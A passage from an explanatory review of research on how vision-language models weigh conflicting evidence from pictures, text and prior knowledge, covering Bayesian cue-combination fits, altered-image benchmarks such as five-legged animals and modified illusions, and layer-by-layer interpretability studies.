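The curves crossed 50% at different places. A model whose curve crosses at a $\Delta H$ of −0.5 follows the two sources equally often only when the text is clearly easier, so it leans toward pictures. The Qwen models' curves crossed at negative values like this one, while the LLaVA models' curves crossed near zero or above it. The crossing point measures preference separately from skill. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but largely because these pictures were easier for it to interpret. When the text and picture were equally uncertain, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for pictures.

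The experimenters also used the model's final output step to convert the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. They then counted how often the leading answer switched between the text's colour and the picture's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when the conflict was close to the model's balance point and 0.71 times otherwise. Switches were rare when the text described a different shape, so they depend on a real contradiction.

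*When Modalities Conflict* treats these oscillations as the internal cause of the model's indecision, which goes further than the evidence. When two answers are almost tied, a small contribution from any layer can change which one leads, so a network that simply adds up evidence would also switch more often near a tie. To show that the switching causes the indecision, an experimenter would have to suppress it and see whether the answers change.

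Another drawback of using entropy to measure evidence is that it may be low because the model's prior already favoured the answer. To separate the evidence from the prior, the experimenter also needs the model's answer when it is given only the question.

### A grid of blur and random words

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) included that extra measurement. Its 2,765 conflicts come from 1,000 scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 real-world scenes. In one, a photograph shows a blue sky, a passage describes it as overcast and grey, and the question asks what colour the sky is. The prompt doesn't specify which source to use, and neither answer counts as correct.

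They degraded each picture with six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and each passage by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its words with random words from other passages. Combining the two gave a six-by-six grid of conditions for every conflict. They resized all the pictures to the same modest size before blurring them, which lowers the risk that a model's own resizing would remove the blur.

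In all four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash), blur moved the preference toward the text's answer, and random words moved it toward the picture's. On scanned documents, the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5 from the picture's answer to the text's, probably because it made small print illegible. The shift was more gradual on the photographs and scenes.

These curves don't show why a model favours one answer. The passage may provide stronger evidence, the model may give more weight to text, or it may have favoured that answer before it received either source. Barua and colleagues used Bayes' rule to separate these possibilities.

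### Deriving the rule

Call the text $t$, the picture $v$, the text's answer $a_T$ and the picture's answer $a_V$. Every run also contains the question, which the formulas leave out. The joint log-odds are

$$s_J=\ln\frac{P(a_T\mid t,v)}{P(a_V\mid t,v)}.$$

A positive number favours the text's answer here, and a negative number favours the picture's. Bayes' rule splits these log-odds into the evidence from both sources together and the prior:

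$$s_J=\ln\frac{P(t,v\mid a_T)}{P(t,v\mid a_V)}+\pi_0,\qquad \pi_0=\ln\frac{P(a_T)}{P(a_V)}.$$

The prior $\pi_0$ is the model's preference between the two answers when it receives only the question.

The next step assumes conditional independence. Given the true colour of the sky, the contents of the passage provide no further information about what the photograph looks like. The joint evidence is then the product of the evidence from each source, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

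$$s_J=e_T+e_V+\pi_0,$$

where $e_T$ is the evidence from the text and $e_V$ is the evidence from the picture. Two witnesses who saw an event from different windows are roughly independent in this sense. If one of them only heard about it from the other, counting both at full strength would be a mistake. Likewise, a caption written by someone who had seen only the same blurred photograph would not be independent evidence. The assumption in this experiment concerns how the model treats its sources, whether or not they really are independent.

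The experimenter can't measure $e_T$ directly, but can measure the log-odds when the model receives only the text. These contain the text's evidence and the prior, so subtracting the prior leaves the evidence. The same works for the picture. If $s_T$ and $s_V$ are the log-odds with one source, then

$$e_T=s_T-\pi_0,\qquad e_V=s_V-\pi_0.$$

Subtracting the prior keeps it from being counted twice. Suppose a model's prior log-odds are −2, which favors "blue", and they become 1 with the grey-sky passage alone and −3.5 with the photograph alone. Adding 1 and −3.5 gives −2.5, which includes the prior twice. Relative to the prior, the passage contributes 3 and the photograph contributes −1.5, so including the prior once gives −2 + 3 − 1.5 = −0.5.

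An ideal reasoner that trusted its own readings would count each source fully. Barua and colleagues allow for a bias by giving each modality a weight:

$$s_J=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

In this rule, the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the same for every item in a collection. Blurring a picture reduces the visual evidence that $\beta_V$ multiplies, but doesn't change $\beta_V$ itself.

Suppose the text evidence is 3.0, the vision evidence is −1.5, the text weight is 0.6, the vision weight is 0.9 and the prior is 0. Then

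$$s_J=0.6\times3.0+0.9\times(-1.5)+0=1.8-1.35=0.45.$$

Log-odds of 0.45 give the text's answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.45})$, or about 61%. The model favours the text even though it gives vision one and a half times the weight. If blur weakens the vision evidence to −0.5, the probability of the text's answer rises to 79%. If a clearer picture strengthens the vision evidence to −3.0, that probability falls to 29%. With the same weights, the model would look text-dominant in one experiment and vision-dominant in the other.

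### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using the 11 grid cells in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the model's preferences on held-out conflicts in the 25 cells in which both were degraded. This tested whether the rule combined evidence correctly in conditions it had not been fitted to, although the experimenters measured each source's evidence afresh.

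They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the overall average. The weighted sum reached 0.80 to 0.86 for three models and 0.69 for Gemma 3. The table compares its scores with those of other rules, averaged over the three collections.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
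| Follow the source with the stronger preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both sources at full weight | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A winner-take-all rule, which follows the source with the stronger preference, trails the weighted sum by 0.22 to 0.35. Barua and colleagues take this as support for blending. But the comparison favors the weighted sum, because they fitted two weights for it and none for winner-take-all. Adding both sources at full weight also uses no fitted weights, and it beats winner-take-all by only 0.03 to 0.11. On the real-world scenes, winner-take-all did slightly better than full-weight addition for three of the four models. A fairer test would compare the weighted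 sum with a rule that multiplies each source by a fitted weight and then follows the stronger one. This experiment doesn't settle the matter, but blending is still more likely, especially since full-weight addition beat winner-take-all by 0.06 to 0.23 in three larger models.

The interaction term is a more convincing test. It lets a sharp picture change how much the passage counts, which conditional independence rules out. Adding it improved $R^2$ by at most 0.001. Attention can mix picture and text at any layer, so their effects did not have to be so close to additive. A random forest, which can fit complicated interactions, also gained at most 0.015 over the weighted sum when Barua and colleagues fitted both on the whole grid.

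The weight of the prior was less consistent. When they let it vary, it was near 1 for three models, as Bayes' rule requires, but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 therefore gives its initial expectation less weight than it should once evidence arrives. Barua and colleagues didn't vary the prior separately from the evidence, but Vankadaru and DuTell fitted a similar additive rule to pictures that contradict what a model expects.

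A fixed habit can't explain these results, or those that Pan and colleagues got with blurred pictures, but shallow associations could explain both. The rule describes what the preference depends on but not how the network computes it. Barua and colleagues asked only one question about each conflict, so they couldn't check whether changing the evidence about the sky also changed the model's answer about, say, the chance of rain.

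### Why the text often wins

The fitted weights help explain why text dominates in some experiments and vision in others. Each cell below gives two ratios. The first is the text weight divided by the vision weight. The second is the average strength of the text evidence divided by that of the vision evidence when both sources are intact.

| Model | Scanned documents | Photographs | Real-world scenes |
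|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 / 1.36 | 1.45 / 1.40 | 1.44 / 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.66 / 1.44 | 0.56 / 2.03 | 0.68 / 2.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 / 1.58 | 1.04 / 1.41 | 1.27 / 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.65 / 1.86 | 0.62 / 2.83 | 0.56 / 3.07 |

The text evidence is stronger in every cell, but Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V give vision more weight on all three collections, which partly or wholly offsets the text's advantage. For Qwen3.5 on scanned documents, the weighted evidence is 2.36 from the text and 2.48 from the picture, so the two almost cancel and the model favours the picture. On real-world scenes it is 2.27 from the text and 1.17 from the picture, because the pictures provide much weaker evidence, and the model favours the text instead.

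Gemma 3 follows the text more than Qwen3.5 does, yet it weights the two sources almost equally on documents and photographs. A model can therefore have a strong tendency to follow text without a large bias in how it combines its sources. According to Barua and colleagues, this largely explains the "blind faith in text" that others have reported.

The explanation is useful, but it doesn't rule out that the models trust text too much. It measures the text's evidence by how far a passage moves the model when there is no picture. A model that believes anything it reads would have very large text evidence by this measure, and its weight could still look balanced. For Qwen3.5 on real-world scenes, the average text evidence is 4.8, which would mean odds of more than 100 to 1 if taken literally. Those odds are high for a sentence or two of unknown origin, so some of the blind faith in text may be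 in $e_T$ instead of in $\beta_T$.

The vision evidence also reflects the models' failures to interpret pictures. Given only a clean picture, the models favoured its answer in 69 to 91% of cases, depending on the model and collection. Given only a clean passage, they favoured its answer in 92 to 96%. Some items were therefore not conflicts for the models, and these items lower the average vision evidence and make the text look stronger by comparison.

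Almost all the fitted weights are below 1, so each source seems to count for less when the other is present. The models' answers may become more cautious when the sources disagree, or the low weights may be a statistical effect, since noise in the measured evidence tends to shrink fitted weights. When Barua and colleagues averaged the data within each cell before fitting, most weights moved closer to 1. The averaging also reduced Qwen2.5's ratio on real-world scenes from 1.44 to 1.09. The preference for vision in Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V barely changed, so it is the more secure finding.

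### Blacked-out pixels and weaker claims

If the weights describe something stable in a model, they should still work when the experimenter damages the sources in a different way. Barua and colleagues blacked out a growing share of each picture's pixels, and had a language model rewrite each passage so that it stayed fluent but supported its answer less and less. In one series, the first version of the passage described skis with the brand's name clearly visible. Later versions mentioned partial lettering, then a well-known French manufacturer, and finally no brand.

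They measured the evidence again under these conditions but kept the weights fitted to the blur and random words. The predictions had an $R^2$ within 0.021 of that achieved by refitting the weights. Across seven models and three collections, refitting always changed the ratio of the text weight to the vision weight by less than 10%, with a median change of 4.5%. The rewritten passages look normal, unlike those with random words, so the weights don't just reflect how the models respond to obvious damage.

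The seven models included larger versions of three of the original four. The weighted sum reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.82 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted the sources almost equally, whereas the 3B model had favoured text on photographs and scenes. Gemma 3 12B favoured vision slightly on all three collections. The Qwen3.5 ratios hardly changed. These differences in weighting may partly explain why larger models tend to follow pictures more often, but three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

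### From log-odds to written answers

The log-odds compare two answers, but a model may be unlikely to write either of them. Gemma 3 is an extreme case. In a check of 90 conflicts, its two candidate answers had a median combined probability of about three in a hundred million at the point where they differed. One reason was capitalisation, since Gemma 3 would write "No" where the experimenter had supplied "no". Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised the combined probability to about 0.6, and Barua and colleagues used that opening whenever Gemma 3 received a picture or passage.

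They also checked whether the log-odds predicted the answer a model gave after reasoning in writing. They presented the conflicts as multiple-choice questions, asked each one twice with the options swapped, and discarded the 20 to 25% of pairs in which the model changed its answer. The remaining choices matched the log-odds in 75 to 82% of cases. Agreement was 82 to 94% in the third of cases with the strongest preferences and 63 to 69% in the third with the weakest.

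So reasoning changes the model's choice in a fair number of close cases. That fits with the large shifts that "Let's think step by step" produced on the coloured shapes. The weighted sum can't explain those shifts, because it predicts a model's preference before it starts to write. Once the model has written a sentence about the passage or the picture, that sentence is also part of its input.

### Blending or switching on numerical answers

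A question about colour forces the model to choose. If an object is red in the picture and blue in the text, "purple" isn't a sensible compromise, so any blending shows only in the probabilities. A question about length or position allows a compromise, so it is closer to the experiments on people.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on estimating the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths and the distance between the ends of a winding path. The models received each problem as an image, as text or as both. The image and text described the same thing, so the experiment tested how models combine sources that do not deliberately conflict. Ma and colleagues used the errors from each source alone to calculate how well a reliability-weighted average would do.

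When they blurred the images, many of the models gave the images less weight in the length task. But accurate models didn't always weight the two sources well. GPT-5 Mini solved the path problem almost perfectly from text and much less well from the image, so it should have nearly ignored the image when it had both. It gave the image too much weight, which made its answers worse than they needed to be. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the reliability-weighted average of its separate text and image answers, so it can't have been merely averaging them. It may have used one version of the problem to interpret the other.

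*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) introduced small conflicts between an image and a sentence and varied the reliability of both. The image showed a marker as a blurry blob on a ruled line, and the sentence gave the marker's position as a range. The image had six levels of blur and noise, and the range had six widths. All six models gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would have, but the increase was only 11 to 82% as large as the ideal observer's.

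However, between 39 and 78% of the individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the rest. The experiments on people took care to rule out this kind of switching. The finding doesn't directly contradict Barua and colleagues, whose log-odds come from a single run on each item and so can't be an average over different trials. But a smooth curve of average preferences is poor evidence that a model blends its sources on any particular question.

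Switching was even clearer when the image was hard to use. After Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler markings, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07. The ideal observer would have given it 0.02 to 0.20, because even a poor source contains some information, but most of these models used almost none of it.

### Where the weights come from

Battaglia and colleagues suggest that the human bias toward sight comes from evolution or from experience of a world in which sight usually locates things better than hearing. For models, the training data is the obvious place to look for a cause, but Barua and colleagues don't explain why the weights they fitted differ.

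Xie and Alanwar looked for such an effect in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was also possible in the scene. When the model had been trained on ten different tasks in the same scene, the robot completed the new task 97% of the time. When each task in training had its own arrangement of objects, the robot completed the new task at most 1% of the time and carried on with the usual one. The instruction was equally clear in both cases, but the model had learned to ignore it when the scene alone had always been enough to identify the task.

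A different robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, didn't ignore the instruction as completely. In the scenes with their own arrangements, it completed the new task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. So the information in the training scenes doesn't fully explain the behavior, and the training method matters too.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to create the effect. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the scene with ten tasks and painted a coloured square in every training image, with a different colour for each task. If a model relies on whatever predicts the task, this one should have learned to use the square and neglect the instruction. Instead, it followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. Removing the square or changing its colour made almost no difference. Xie and Alanwar think the base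 model could already use instructions, which were enough to fit the training data, so it had little to gain from learning what the squares meant.

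## Pictures that contradict common knowledge: extra legs and altered illusions

A photograph of a five-legged dog creates a conflict even without a caption, because the picture supports "five" and the model's prior knowledge of dogs supports "four". An experimenter can't blur or scramble this prior as they could a passage of text. They can only alter the picture or choose a subject for which the prior is weaker.

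In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a set of 1,392 test images. They asked neutral questions about the images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often suggested the wrong answer in the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows the opposite, so the wording could have caused an error.

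### How the pictures were made

To make the animal pictures, the team had one model list 100 well-known species and another draw each from the side and then add a leg. People checked the results and kept one clear picture per species, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also made the logos, and code produced the flags, boards, illusions and grids. Each picture appears at three sizes.

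Image generators are also biased toward familiar versions of objects. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar problem. Only 110 of its 302 pictures with altered counts passed review, compared with 120 of 135 with altered colours, although some failed because they were ambiguous or badly drawn.

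The accuracies below are averages for five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Alteration | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed stripes, rings or other features | 207 | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
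| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half original, half altered | 396 | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

The average score over the seven subjects is 17.05%, but the illusions inflate it. They have yes-or-no questions and half of the illusions are unaltered, so guessing would score about 50% on them. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

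The errors were also predictable. On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. When Vo and colleagues asked whether an altered picture showed the usual version ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), the models were right 25% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. The expectation doesn't have to come from training. The grids were new patterns that no model could have memorised, yet over half of the wrong counts matched the number you would expect from the surrounding cells.

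### Whether the models could see the extra leg

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, so they had learned about the subjects. This doesn't show that they could count, because a model that didn't use the legs in the picture would also answer "four" for a normal dog.

Other evidence makes poor vision an unlikely reason for models to miscount the legs. People could count them almost perfectly after two seconds. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models that almost never gave the right count, and found that a decoder could redraw the extra leg from their internal activations in over 90% of cases.

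Answering "four" can be sensible in principle. If a model starts with odds of a million to one that a dog has four legs (log-odds of 13.8), and its reading of the picture favours five by 99 to one (4.6), the additive rule from the previous section still favours four by 9.2. But these pictures are clear, and the relevant prior is about what pictures show. Although five-legged dogs are very rare, anyone with an image editor can make a picture of one.

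### What helped and what did not

Telling the models to double-check, telling them to rely only on the image, and raising the resolution all made little difference. Adding the subject's name to the picture (writing "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, for example) lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Vo and colleagues also put labeled examples of animals with extra legs in the prompt, but this didn't help, and o4-mini sometimes disputed the labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reaches a more hopeful conclusion in its title, so examples may have failed only with those models or pictures.

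Cutting the target out of its background helped much more. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the expected one fell from 76% to 35%. That fall is about twice the rise in accuracy, so many answers moved from the expected number to another wrong number. Weakening the expectation therefore exposed a lot of ordinary miscounting. Having less clutter may also have made the cut-outs easier to read.

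On a subset of the questions, the accuracy of models that reason before answering rose with the length of their reasoning to about 40%, then fell. This is only a correlation, and a model may reason longer because a question is hard. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with code raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used the tools on just 30% of the questions.

Training had a larger effect. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which were trained specifically to count, averaged 36% accuracy. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. On the VLMBias animals, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 0% to 34.6% and the 7B model's from 0% to 21.8%. The gains on logos, flags and the other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so the training improved leg counting but apparently didn't teach the models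 to rely on the picture in general.

### Illusions with the illusion removed

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal to most people when one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has arrowheads pointing inward. The illusion is so famous that a model could answer "equal" without comparing the lines, so a better test is to make the lines unequal and ask again.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this for 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. They also made a control for each picture by removing the part that causes the illusion, which in this case leaves two plain lines. They asked each question in both directions ("Are the lines equal?" and "Are they different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that answered both at random would score about 0.25.

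These are the scores of four models on the Müller-Lyer illusion:

| Model | Original | Original, no arrowheads | Altered | Altered, no arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Without the controls, the first three models would look the same, because they all answer "equal" whether or not the lines are equal. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 can nearly always tell the lines apart once the arrowheads are removed, so it is probably recalling the famous answer when they are present. Qwen2.5-VL-32B can hardly ever tell the lines apart even without arrowheads, so it fails because it can't see the difference. GPT-5 falls between the two. In about half of the altered pictures, it could tell that the plain lines differed but gave the famous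 answer when they had arrowheads. In most of the others, it failed even with plain lines, so recall of the illusion isn't needed to explain those errors.

GPT-5 followed the same pattern across all 27 illusions. Its accuracy fell from 91.7% on the originals to 4.5% on the altered versions, and from 96.6% to 52.2% on the controls. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second:

$$R=\frac{91.7-4.5}{96.6-52.2}\approx 1.97.$$

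They take a ratio well above 1 as a sign that memory is overriding sight. For Claude Opus 4.1 the ratio is 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and sight. This interpretation is less convincing, because removing the illusion raised Opus's accuracy by about 21 points on both the original and the altered pictures, which one would also expect if the extra shapes merely made the pictures harder to read.

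The same doubt applies to all the controls. Removing the arrowheads takes away a cue to a well-known answer, but it also makes it easier to see where each line ends. Arrowheads can matter in other ways too, since Qwen3-VL-235B did far better on the altered pictures with them than without them. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger, which is odd because a bigger difference between two lines should be easier to see. The controls may therefore not measure visual perception alone.

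### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues also tested the 11 size illusions with a long instruction to ignore world knowledge and typical patterns and compare only what is visible. With this instruction, GPT-5's scores changed substantially.

| Pictures | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to ignore prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original illusions | 98.4% | 14.1% |
| Altered illusions | 2.0% | 66.0% |
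| Original controls | 100% | 100% |
| Altered controls | 59.9% | 65.4% |

They conclude that the prompt switches GPT-5 from recalling to looking, and that it could see the difference all along. The results on the altered illusions alone would support this, because GPT-5 now does as well on them as on the controls, but the results on the original illusions don't fit. If GPT-5 were now comparing the lines carefully, it should still have judged the equal lines equal, as it did on every control.

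GPT-5's average over the original and altered illusions fell from 50% to 40%. Answering "equal" every time would score 50%, so the prompt didn't make GPT-5 any better at telling equal from unequal. The prompt may have led the model to reject the well-known answer and give the opposite one. Or the arrowheads may have started to make equal lines seem unequal to the model, as they do to people. Claude Opus 4.1 shifted in the same way but less, losing 18 points on the originals and gaining 21 on the altered versions. Three smaller Qwen models improved on both.

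Li and colleagues tested this kind of control more directly. They asked six small open models each question twice, once telling them to consider only the image and once telling them to ignore it. On average, the models ranked the right answer higher under both instructions for just 14.7% of the items. They could fail under either instruction. For example, one model was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the picture, but it still said that watermelon rinds are red.

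When a sentence stated the same odd fact in place of the picture, the figure rose to 43.4%. The models were about equally good at ignoring a picture (68.9%) and a sentence (69.5%), but they followed the picture only 45.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the sentence. The difference comes almost entirely from failures to use the picture. This may be partly because the sentence contains the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture.

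### Models with different expectations

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) challenged VLMBias's assumption that every model expects the same thing. When six models answered questions without a picture, agreement between them was below 80%. Models could also correctly answer over 15% of the questions in existing tests without seeing the picture.

Some of these right answers were lucky guesses, and some came from questions that hinted at the answer, such as one asking what was unusual about a rose's colour. In other cases the model had an unusual prior that already matched the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prior, for example, is that dolphins are pink, so it could give the right colour for a pink dolphin without using the picture, and accuracy alone would still count the answer as evidence that it had used it.

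Vankadaru and DuTell dealt with this by checking each model's own expectation first, and Ma and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. Their test has 4,500 pictures of things that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon, or a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Each model first chooses from four options without the picture. The experimenters discard the items it gets right and then measure how often it sticks to its first answer:

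$$\text{prior adherence}=\frac{\text{items where the picture leaves the wrong answer unchanged}}{\text{items answered wrongly without the picture}}.$$

The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 chose the right answer in 69.9% of the conflicts, and about 87% of its errors repeated its prior answer, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The screening removed only 39 items for GPT-5.5, so the objection matters most for weaker models and for older tests with badly worded questions.

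A picture can also have a large effect on a model without changing its answer. If the picture raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 40%, the model may still choose its old answer, but the log-odds of the right answer have risen by 4.2. Ma and colleagues measured this shift in the open models. Very large shifts were more common in larger models, but very small shifts were not correspondingly rarer. In these models the picture tends to have either a very large effect or almost none. This is less like the smooth weighing of blurred pictures against garbled text.

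The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. In Ma and colleagues' results, average adherence to priors mostly fell as models grew, from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion in the Qwen2.5-VL family, although they state that it doesn't improve with scale. Their claim is better supported for some categories of question than overall. The two studies may disagree because Vo and colleagues used one expected answer for all models, which would make a small model with unusual or weak expectations look less biased.

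Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce adherence in Qwen3-VL-8B, which started at 42.7%. A prompt to focus on the image lowered it to 40.6%, but step-by-step reasoning raised it to 47.7%. Training that penalised prior-driven answers lowered it to 32.1% but also damaged what the model knew. Its score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about pictures in many academic subjects, fell from 55.9% to 41.9%. Training on short written descriptions of rare but real cases lowered adherence to 35.1% without that loss. This improvement from text alone suggests that part of the problem is overconfidence in the prior, which a model can correct by learning that exceptions exist.

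Expectations also affect how models perform on more practical tasks. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026), ten models read the relationships in software diagrams correctly 74.1% of the time when the arrows pointed the expected way and 46.4% of the time when they were reversed. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which includes fashion, industrial objects and medical images, also found that models shown altered pictures systematically erred toward what they expected to see.

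### Newer models

Models failed VLMBias almost completely in 2025, but at least one newer model does much better. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3%, compared with about 20% for the best of the original five models. The model also scored between 70% and 90% on four other older tests of this kind. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures, because VLMBias has been public since 2025.

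Models still do poorly on new altered pictures. Lan and colleagues built an automated system that generates such pictures, discards every question about them that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly, and sends the rest to people to check. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had average scores between 17.8% and 31.3% on the resulting test. The models counted altered parts, such as the legs of a five-legged chair, correctly in 14 to 26% of cases. They did better with strange materials, such as a furry ceramic mug (28 to 52%).

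None of the models scored above 10% when an unexpected object replaced a familiar one, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. Scoring on this part is strict, because a model gets credit only if it answers four questions correctly about the original and edited pictures.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the system kept only questions that one strong model, Gemini, had got wrong. The other five models had no part in the selection and also did badly, so the failures aren't peculiar to Gemini. The test also required an immediate short answer with no reasoning, and the models might do better with time to count.

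Informal tests gave similar results. In August 2026 the newsletter AGI Friday described giving models a picture of a hand with six digits. OpenAI's Sol answered wrongly until told to count systematically, and then got it right, three times in a row. Claude Opus 5 counted five fingers and a thumb and remarked that the picture looked mangled or generated. In a broader test of vision, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many problems that Google's Gemini models could not.

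Nobody seems to have published results on any of these benchmarks for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Judging by their predecessors, these models probably count the legs correctly in most of the old VLMBias pictures, but may still give the expected number for an unfamiliar object when they have to answer immediately.

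## An eagle where a parrot is expected: tracing the choice inside the model

The experiments with extra legs and altered illusions measured only the models' answers, so they can't show where in a network the prior overrides the image. In 2025, two groups looked for that point inside small open models.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, edited pictures so that, for example, a strawberry was blue or a fly was bigger than a strawberry. They showed the pictures to three models of about 7 billion parameters and asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The models named the altered colour correctly 82 to 84% of the time. They answered the question about most strawberries correctly 84 to 87% of the time when the picture showed the usual colour, but only 38 to 47% of the time when it showed the altered one. Here the models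 followed the picture when they should have used what they knew, which is the opposite of the failure with five-legged dogs, but a large patch of blue is also much easier to notice than a fifth leg.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then tracked the models' provisional answers at the last position, layer by layer. When LLaVA-NeXT received a picture of a blue strawberry and the question about what color most strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, and "blue" overtook it near the end. They conclude that predictions start from the prior and shift to the picture in the mid-to-late layers.

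This describes LLaVA-NeXT well, but it is a weak basis for generalising. The question asked what colour most strawberries are, so "red" should have come up. When the question was instead about the strawberry in the picture, "blue" was already ahead by the middle layers and "red" rose only slightly. With the question about most strawberries, the leading colour changed in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's runs, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In Janus-Pro, the changes went toward the prior slightly more often than toward the picture.

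They then used the two questions to steer the models. For each altered picture $i$, they recorded the activations $h$ at the last position of layer $l$ under both questions and averaged the difference over all $D$ pictures:

$$S^l=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^l_{i,\text{this}}-h^l_{i,\text{most}}\right).$$

Adding $S^l$ at several neighbouring layers changed 90 to 94% of the targeted answers from the prior's colour to the picture's. Subtracting it changed 46 to 57% in the other direction, so the models were easier to steer toward the picture than toward the prior. But $S^l$ comes from the difference between two questions, so adding it may change which question the model answers rather than how much it relies on the picture.

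Ortu and colleagues took stranger scenes from WHOOPS, a collection of 500 implausible pictures. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

The direct contributions of attention tended to favour the picture's answer and those of the MLPs the prior's answer, most strongly in the upper layers. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer directed about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with less than 30% for the 20 heads that most favoured the prior's. Strengthening the prior-favouring heads' attention to the text and weakening the picture-favouring heads' attention to the picture raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of prior answers from 27% to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 random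 heads had little effect.

### What the choice depends on

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell combined pictures from both studies with a third collection, ViLP, to make a set of 2,320 conflicts. They tested eleven open models with eight architectures. Emu3, for example, converts the picture into tokens from its own vocabulary, while Llama-3.2 keeps the picture outside the text sequence, and certain layers retrieve information from it.

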